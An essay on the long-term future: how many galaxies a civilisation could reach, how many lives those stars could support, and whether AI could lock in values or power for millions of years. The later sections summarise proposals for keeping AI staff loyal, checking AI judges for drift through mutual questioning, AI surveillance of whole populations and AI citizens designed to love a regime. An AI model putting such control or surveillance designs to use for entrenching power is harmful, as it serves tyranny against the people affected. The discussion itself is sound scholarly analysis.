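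Ord measures this limit using the distances to galaxies today. On that scale, light emitted at the Big Bang could never travel further than 62.9 billion light years. In the 13.8 billion years so far it has covered 46.4 billion, the radius of the observable universe. A signal sent now could cover only the remaining 16.5 billion, which is why the affectable universe is so much smaller than the observable one. Even if they travelled at the speed of light, settlers who went more than about 8.2 billion light years away could never send a message home.

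### The cost of waiting a century

The edge of the affectable universe moves inwards by about one light year each year, and about three galaxies become unreachable. Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are still reachable and puts the yearly loss at one part in 5 billion. Waiting a century would therefore lose about 300 galaxies, or one part in 50 million. On the total view, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by more than two millionths of a percentage point.

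Wasted starlight is a larger loss, but still only one part in 10 million if the stars could support people for a billion years. Much longer delays do matter. We would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies by waiting a million years, about 2% by waiting 100 million years, and about 20% by waiting a billion. After some 150 billion years, we could reach only the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the 54 or so other galaxies that gravity holds together with it.

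### Launching probes at every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, ask what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy within range. Their plan has four stages:

1. Machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of panels, and each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. The work takes 31 years, and most of the planet disappears in the last four.
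2. Electromagnetic launchers fire probes directly at the target galaxies, with at most a stop or two to avoid dust and obstacles near home.
3. Each probe coasts until it nears its destination and then fires a rocket to slow down.
4. The probe lands on an asteroid, copies itself, builds another swarm and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

In this plan, the part of the probe that copies itself weighs only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree, and that the data for a brain's connections would add almost no weight. Most of a probe's mass is fuel for stopping. The amount needed rises steeply with speed, so the type of rocket determines how fast the probe can go.

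| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass at launch | Range in light years | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

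The times assume that the swarm converts a third of the Sun's output into usable energy and that the launchers waste half of it. The probes' ranges are short for their speeds because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe. A probe that kept firing its engine to stay at half the speed of light could travel about 8.2 billion light years and reach roughly eight times as many galaxies as the fission probe.

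These figures rest on well-established physics for the Sun's output, the energy of fast-moving objects and the fuel a rocket needs to stop. The engineering is almost entirely assumed. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. Acorns make tiny builders plausible, but they don't show that one could still work after billions of years in space.

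The plan would still work with a much heavier builder. With a payload of 500 tonnes, the swarm would need between about 900 and 11,400 years to collect the energy for the launch, which is still short compared with the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg worry more about rocket efficiency and dust. If the fission engine got half as much energy from its uranium, the probe would need about 300 times as much mass at launch, and collecting the energy would take six days instead of half an hour.

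Dust could do more damage. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they round this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require 31¹⁰ probes, or about 820 trillion, unless engineers found a way to shield them. Armstrong and Sandberg say this would make it hard to leave the Local Group. But their formula implies that even with that much dust, 31 probes would be enough for one to travel a tenth of the distance, a range that includes about 4 million galaxies.

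### From stars to lives

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, or 2 × 10²⁰ at 99%. These figures match the galaxy counts in the table if an average galaxy has about 50 billion stars. Ord gives a higher figure, between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, for everything that light could reach.

Bostrom's estimate of how many emulated people these stars could support rounds each quantity to a power of ten:

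| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Stars within reach | 10²⁰ |
| Operations per second powered by one star | 10⁴⁷ |
| Seconds for which a star shines | 10¹⁸ |
| Total operations | 10⁸⁵ |
| Operations for 100 years of one emulated life | 10²⁷ |
| Emulated lives | 10⁵⁸ |

The second row comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits each second. The fifth row assumes that an emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations a second. A century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds.

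The energy estimate is about right for a typical star. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. For a star of half the Sun's mass, that is at most about 10⁴⁴ joules, the amount the table implies. Dropping matter into black holes might release over 50 times as much. The computing estimate is more doubtful, because an ordinary arithmetic operation may erase thousands of bits, and counting them would reduce 10⁵⁸ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

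For biological people, Bostrom supposes that a tenth of the stars have a planet that people could live on or make habitable. If each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives per planet. With 10¹⁹ planets, the total is 10³⁵, or 10²³ times fewer than the emulated lives. (On the total view, this gap matters only if emulations are conscious.)

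The number of possible lives depends heavily on how many operations per second it takes to emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which would allow 10⁶¹ and 10⁴⁶ lives respectively. Even 10⁴⁶ is 100 billion times the estimate for biological lives. The speed of the probes matters much less. Slowing them from 99% to 50% of the speed of light reduces the number of reachable stars to about a thirtieth.

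### Neighbours who got there first

These totals assume that no other civilisation claims the stars. If humans could send probes between galaxies, older civilisations could have done so already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Nobody has seen any sign of such probes. Perhaps civilisations able to send them are extremely rare, which would leave plenty of room for humanity.

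In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and three colleagues offer a different explanation, usually known as the grabby aliens model. They suppose that life must pass several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation. With six such steps, the chance of producing one grows with the sixth power of time, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to do so. Because small stars can shine for trillions of years, most civilisations should appear in the distant future, which makes humanity look strangely early.

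Hanson and his colleagues argue that a civilisation like ours can appear only before space fills up with "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and prevent new ones from arising in their territory. The absence of visible aliens then suggests that grabby civilisations expand very fast. Ord explains that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway here when astronomers could first see it, and a faster one would give even less warning.

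By the model's estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants might meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. If they ended up with that many galaxies instead of 4.1 billion, Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives would fall to between about 10⁵³ and 10⁵⁶.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that humanity is early. If planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, humanity's timing may need no explanation. But if the model is right, humanity would lose more by delaying. If humanity and its neighbours would expand at the same speed and meet in a billion years, starting a century late would lose humanity about one part in 7 million of its territory, which the neighbours would use instead.

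### If dark energy is changing

Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, called w. Constant dark energy has a w of −1. Ord says his conclusions would be roughly the same for any value between −1 and −1/3. If w stayed above −1/3, expansion would stop accelerating and there would be no fixed limit on the number of reachable galaxies. If it stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms.

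In March 2025, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, strengthened earlier hints that dark energy is weakening. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a later result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined DESI's map with data on exploding stars, the clustering of galaxies and the afterglow of the Big Bang. Their best estimate of w today is −0.82. If dark energy were constant, a mismatch this large would occur by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want odds of more than a million to one before they announce a discovery. The mismatch became somewhat weaker or stronger when they left out any one kind of data, but it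 never disappeared.

A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars, which Lea (2026) describes in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, also suggests that dark energy may be changing. However, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a universe where dark energy was constant on average. One of them inferred a change like DESI's because matter was spread unevenly. Twenty observers are too few to show how often this would happen, but the result is a good reason to be cautious about the evidence that dark energy is changing.

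If Abbott and colleagues' best fit held in the future, w would rise above −1/3 once the distances between galaxies had grown by about 80%. But the formula only summarises past data, so it is a poor guide that far ahead. In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, Gialamas (2026) finds a 93.8% probability that expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse, but only within one simple model. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) calls a collapse a remote possibility. A collapse would bring galaxies closer together but destroy everyone in them.

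Better evidence on dark energy should come in June 2027, when the team behind Euclid, a European space telescope, is due to release the data needed for cosmology (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*). Whatever the data show, changes in dark energy would probably take billions of years to alter what a civilisation could reach, so they hardly affect how much it would lose by waiting a century.

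### Whether to wait for a colder universe

A civilisation may also have a reason to save its energy for later, because under Landauer's principle erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and the expansion of the universe is cooling it. Ord calculates that the temperature will stop falling at about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero in 1.4 trillion years. The same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as at today's background temperature. He treats this as an upper bound, since nobody knows whether a computer could work in such cold, and it would have to run extremely slowly to avoid warming up.

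Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that aliens might be lying dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published a rebuttal in 2019. Erasing a bit means moving its disorder somewhere else, and they argue that the dormancy theory wrongly assumes this disorder can only go into the background radiation. The universe still contains vast amounts of matter that could become more disordered. A computer could transfer disorder to this matter one bit at a time, and the exchange would be no better in a colder universe. Waiting would therefore lose its supposed advantage, though it remains unclear how much of that matter engineers could use.

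An emulated person might outlive the stars but would almost certainly still die eventually. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that a civilisation could make a finite supply of energy last for ever by thinking more and more slowly. Ord points out that such schemes need structures that keep growing, but that constant dark energy limits how large any connected structure can be. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, conclude that endless conscious life is implausible in any universe, though they allow that exotic physics might make it possible.

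## Could values or power be fixed for millions of years?

No government has kept its aims for more than a tiny fraction of a star's lifetime. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of the causes that have made governments fall or change. They think someone could then build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution or that anyone should.

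### How an institution could keep its aims

Suppose the world's most powerful countries agree on a constitution and want it to hold for a million years. They would first have to record what it means. A written text leaves out too much. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. If emulation existed, the founders could store copies of their minds to answer such questions. Otherwise they could train an AI to understand the constitution and spend years discussing difficult cases with it. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

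The record must then survive. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance per year of an error in one particular rule, and at the end of each year a computer compares the copies and restores the version most of them contain. With three copies, the computer restores the wrong version only if at least two have the error, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as copies are added.

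| Number of copies | Chance that the wrong version wins in a year | Average number of failures in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 9 | 0.0000012% | 0.01 |

Real computers make far fewer errors than this, and error-correcting codes need less storage than whole copies. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. But the method depends on the copies failing independently. If a disaster corrupted every copy once every 10,000 years, there would be at least 100 failures in a million years, however many copies there were. The institution would therefore keep its copies on different continents, and eventually on different planets, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

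The institution would also need staff. Past regimes have depended on soldiers and officials with their own aims, who could rebel or let a rebellion succeed. AI systems could do all of this work if their goals matched the institution's. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, which is known as the alignment problem. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and a government without rivals could spend years studying each system before relying on it. The founders might also accept goals slightly different from their own, since the alternative is to trust many future generations to pass their values on.

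AI staff would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their goals. The institution could therefore keep its original minds in storage and start up fresh copies as judges whenever a case was new or important. A fresh judge would know nothing of the past 10,000 years, and whoever briefed it could influence its verdict. To guard against this, several copies could hear the evidence in different orders and then compare their conclusions. Copies that knew less could question those that knew more, and raise the alarm if the latter had abandoned the original aims. If some argument kept changing the judges' minds, the institution could ban the argument, or even end all research in philosophy. (If the judges were conscious, repeatedly waking and resetting them might be a serious wrong.)

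Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it starts with unchallenged military and economic power. It would need to prevent others from building weapms of mass destruction, from creating an equally strong rival, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. Natural disasters would threaten it less than they threaten people. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their damage by filling the air with dust and killing crops, but AI staff wouldn't need crops and could run on nuclear power.

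In the extreme case, one AI could watch each person. In 2022, renting chips that perhaps matched a brain's processing power cost about $10 an hour. (Emulating a brain would take far more processing power.) Watching 8 billion people at that price would have cost $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper every decade, and a hundredfold fall in price would reduce the bill to $7 trillion. Emulated people would be even easier to watch. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, points out that whoever controls their computer could program their world to reset if anything important changed.

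### The less certain steps

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think there are solid arguments that an institution could store its values and suppress rivals. They are less sure that its AI staff would adopt and keep its goals. They know of no convincing reason why that would be impossible, but they cannot rule out every source of change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly firmly support a probability of at least 20%. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society that stopped all progress would rarely encounter anything new.

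Loyalty is a bigger worry than storage. Voting removes random mistakes, but copies of one mind probably share its weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one judge may mislead them all. Suppose a judge is wrong in 1% of cases, and a tenth of those mistakes come from a flaw that every copy shares. The judges will still be wrong in at least 0.1% of cases however many of them vote, which is at least 1,000 mistakes a year if they decide a million cases a year. Most of these mistakes might be harmless, but one could do serious harm if it changed the rules for choosing judges. Giving the judges different experiences would help only with flaws that experience can correct.

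Careful thought might also limit which values anyone could lock in. If every society that reasoned well reached the same moral conclusions, an institution could keep different values only by refusing to think about certain questions.

The argument about rivals is solid only for an institution that already dominates the world, and it gives no reason to expect that any institution will become dominant. However, MacAskill suggests that lock-in might not need a single dominant power. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it. Each would have to inspect the other's systems closely enough to be sure of their goals, which nobody can yet do.

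### Rulers who do not die

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. An AI trained to imitate him closely could have served the same purpose, and such an AI will probably arrive before emulation. Some current rulers are at least interested in living longer. Krotoski (2025), in *To them, ageing is a technical problem*, recalls that a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living for ever.

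Ending ageing might do less for dictators than this suggests. Anders Sandberg used records of past political leaders to estimate how long dictators would rule if they did not age, and got an average of about 16 years instead of 12. Relatively few dictators die of old age in office. Most lose power to ambitious people in their own circle, and ending ageing would not remove those rivals.

A dictator's death does not usually bring down the regime. *When Dictators Die* (2016) reports that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were then at least 69, and concludes that their deaths would probably leave their systems of government in place. But a regime's ideology can change even if the regime survives. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. China's Communist Party kept power after Mao died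 in 1976, but it soon allowed private business, which Mao might have kept banning had he lived longer.

Sandberg's estimate is also a poor guide to emulated rulers because it removes ageing but not the threat from ambitious generals. If a dictator who does not age has a 6% chance of losing power each year, the average reign is about 17 years, and only one dictator in 500 lasts a century. If loyal AI systems replace the generals and cut the risk to 0.1% a year, the average reign is 1,000 years, and nine dictators in ten last a century. Immortality is therefore much more dangerous with loyal AI systems than without them.

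Copies of the ruler might not be loyal, though. Human goals are partly selfish, so each copy would care about its own comfort and power. Stalin trusted almost nobody, and a copy of him would have good reason to distrust the others. A dictator would be safer with AI officials that had never wanted to rule, so emulation would help mainly by keeping the dictator alive.

Democracies already replace their leaders without waiting for them to die. Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup argues that democratic leaders have not grown older because democratic institutions ensure regular turnover. Term limits would work equally well on leaders who never aged, as long as those leaders could not abolish the limits.

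### Designed successors and edited minds

Values could outlast the people who hold them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose designers would choose their preferences. A dictator could keep power without secret police by filling a country with AI citizens who sincerely loved the regime.

Free societies might do something similar without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas gain acceptance mainly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with the ideas. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on people who grow up disagreeing with their elders. Well-meaning designers would be tempted to create minds that shared the morality of the day. If people in 1700 had been able to do this, they might have produced many generations who saw nothing wrong with slavery.

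People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer who became an emulation might choose to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence, and a party member might prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Social pressure could lead moderate people to make permanent the opinions their neighbours considered decent. Some of these changes would be hard to undo because the person would no longer want to undo them. For example, a person who acquired the desire to obey a certain teacher, and to keep that desire, would refuse any offer to remove it.

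Such precise editing would take far more knowledge than emulation, because changing one belief and leaving the rest intact would require understanding how a brain produces thought. Designed successors are the more immediate danger, because developers already shape the preferences of AI systems, though crudely.

### Turning ten years into a million

A government would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself secure for ten years, uses those years to become secure for the next 20, and then uses those to become secure for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

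Seventeen such periods add up to 1.3 million years. If the government has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has a 42% chance of surviving them all. If it had a 95% chance of surviving every ten-year period, it would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The argument therefore depends on the yearly risk halving every time the period doubles. Past governments have not achieved this, but they had no way to stop their leaders from dying or to choose what their successors would want.

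Ordinary self-interest could start the process. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AI might greatly speed up technology and politics. If it made wars and coups happen 100 times as often, one year would bring as many as a century does now. People who wanted only to live out their lives in safety would have to make the world much more stable. They might build surveillance and treaty enforcement systems to do this, and later leaders could easily extend them.

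Lock-in also becomes more likely over time. Karnofsky observes that a society keeps having new chances to adopt it, but may never have another chance to change once it does. If the probability were 1% per century, there would be a 63% chance of lock-in within 10,000 years. To avoid eventual lock-in, a society would have to push the yearly probability towards zero and keep it there.

Many rulers have tried to make their beliefs permanent. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect, killed about 200,000 people. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but her successor outlawed the Mass a few years later. These cases show that the motive is common, but Mary's failure makes them weaker evidence that anyone could succeed for long. MacAskill's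 personal estimate is nevertheless that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

### Who would own the stars

If star systems are easy to defend, space settlement could make a distribution of power permanent even without a dictator. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the resulting distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. MacAskill considers three ways to divide the systems initially: letting whoever arrives first keep each one, auctioning them, or having governments allocate them according to some principle.

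The United States illustrates how much the choice matters. It has about 4% of the world's people and produces about a quarter of its output. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service.

| Method | What determines each share | Rough American share on present figures |
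|---|---|---|
| First claim | Ability to get there | 99% |
| Auction | Money to bid with | 25% |
| Equal allocation per person | Population | 4% |

These shares could change greatly before anyone can reach another star, and launching rockets from Earth is not the same as sending probes between stars. But the 25-fold difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from the method.

Letting whoever arrives first claim parts of space requires no agreement in advance, so it is the most likely result if nobody does anything. It also rewards moving quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that competition over space could make war between great powers more likely.

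An auction would remove the race, and governments could share the proceeds among people who did not want a galaxy. However, it would favour whoever was rich then, and soon after AGI that might be a few owners of AI companies.

Allocating resources by a principle could give everyone a share, but only if people agreed on the principle. Equal shares for each country would give Tuvalu as much as India, while equal shares for each person would require planners to decide whether every copy of an emulation counts as a person. If they decided wrongly, defence dominance would make the mistake very hard to correct.

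Leases would let later generations divide the stars again only if someone could evict settlers whose leases had run out. Nobody could do that if territory is easy to defend, so temporary rules would work much better before the ships left than afterwards. This supports Forethought's proposal to delay settlement.

The problem may arise sooner within the solar system. Forethought points out that a country or company that captured much of the Sun's energy could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Suppose two rivals build factories in space that double in number every year, and one starts three years earlier. The leader will have eight times as many factories as its rival, and will still hold 89% of the total when the raw materials run out.

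The rival might not wait for that. Parrack and Davidson discuss jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as ways to fight back. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to dominate space but refrain from using it.

Companies as well as countries could gain this kind of power. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares space companies to the European East India Companies, which also blurred the line between business and government on a frontier where the law was unclear. Britain eventually took over the territories its company had ruled. A government might find it harder to take over from a company that had far more energy than the whole Earth.

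The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which lets all countries explore and use space and gives them free access to every part of the Moon and other celestial bodies. No country may claim sovereignty over any of these by occupation, use or any other means, so governments cannot acquire territory by claiming it first. But Forethought notes that it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty, and the United States takes a very permissive view of companies that extract resources in space. The treaty contains no method for dividing star systems, and any member can withdraw with a year's notice.

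MacAskill suggests adding a clause to future space laws that would forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for verified scientific missions. He thinks it might meet little resistance now because almost nobody expects to make the trip. Governments have not discussed the matter seriously for the same reason.

### Competition, drift and distance

Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that cities, nations and companies can last indefinitely but often change their aims. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "rots" and people have to keep rewriting it. He can also easily imagine a world of immortals who compete forever, with none of them in charge.

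The comparison with software is only partly right. A stored program does not change, but it stops being useful because the machines and tasks around it do. The same could happen to a locked-in institution. Fresh copies of its original minds would preserve its values, but the institution might lose to rivals with newer and better AI. It can keep using outdated minds only if it has no serious competitors, so the dispute is mostly about whether competition will end.

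Karnofsky agrees that this is the weak point. He considers lock-in one of the two least secure parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most of the usual causes of change, including death, new generations, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their people, but it seems to him much less likely to end attacks from outside. Those might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the great powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easy to defend. He says he is far from confident in his thinking about all this.

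Lasting competition might not keep the future open either. If the most aggressive and hard-working minds kept winning, they would eventually fill the galaxy and do little except compete for resources. That outcome would have been predictable, even though nobody chose it. Karnofsky contrasts this with a world of real freedom and variety, which people might have to protect from dictators and unlimited competition.

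Hanson has a separate worry about cultural drift. As *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains it, societies with harmful customs once tended to lose out to others through war and famine. There are now far fewer separate cultures and much less war and famine, so harmful customs can spread unchecked. A world government without rivals would be fully exposed to this danger. It could use its stored judges to stop its values from drifting, but if its original values were harmful, no competitor would exist to replace it.

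In Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that market competition between AI systems could end the drift, provided people neither shield AI from the market nor force it to keep human values. One reader objected that the most obvious adaptation for such systems would be to do without humans. Hanson has since turned to another remedy in Overcoming Bias' *The End Of Culture*, which favours deliberately steering culture rather than leaving the selection of customs to accident. Steering a whole culture would probably take powerful institutions, but Hanson warned in 2022 that powerful central institutions could themselves fix values in place.

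Distance is another difficulty, because a settlement 10,000 light years away would wait 20,000 years for an answer from the judges at home. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that every expedition could carry the same stored minds, along with an agreed procedure for settling differences if two groups later met. The arrangement would have to work almost everywhere. If each of a million settlements had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of abandoning the original values, about ten would do so within a million years. Those ten would keep only their own territory if defence were easy, but one of them might conquer the other settlements if attack were easy.

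Aliens could also end a lock-in, since they might be as powerful as the institution they met. Hanson expects that meeting in roughly a billion years, so he thinks it is a mistake to talk of values lasting forever. This is a good objection to a claim about trillions of years, but a regime could still last for about a billion years before the aliens arrived. An institution that survived until the expansion of space had isolated its group of galaxies would never meet outsiders after that.

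### When stability is good

Other things besides basic human rights may be worth making permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say many groups might want a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. An institution could also block all changes except those made in ways its founders approved, such as through democratic votes or moral argument. It would use much of the same technology as a permanent dictatorship, but its citizens could still correct it.

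To prevent a bad lock-in, people may themselves have to lock something in, a paradox that MacAskill has described and Hanson quotes in his review. They might, for example, need permanent rules to stop any one country from dominating the others. Hanson replies that a power strong enough to enforce such rules could do what they were meant to prevent. His reply is strong against a single world government but weaker against rules that several countries enforce on one another, though these would fail if one country pulled far ahead.

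Permanently fixing even basic rights carries some risk. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can see yet. A charter of rights written in 1750 might well have protected slave owners' property. Securing the means of correcting mistakes, such as free speech, fair elections and the right to leave, would be safer than deciding forever which minds count or how many there should be.

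A slow procedure for changing the rules could protect good ones without preserving bad ones indefinitely. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of wrongly wanting to abolish a basic right. If one generation can abolish it alone, the chance that the right disappears within 100 generations is 63%. If two generations in a row have to agree, the chance falls to about 1%. Under the same requirement, a bad rule that each generation had a 90% chance of rejecting would last only a little more than two generations on average.

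Slow amendment works only if each generation decides for itself. People who designed their successors could decide the second vote in advance, and people who never died could cast it themselves. A society that relied on slow amendment would therefore have to limit how far anyone could design the opinions of new minds, and find some substitute for generations among people who did not age.
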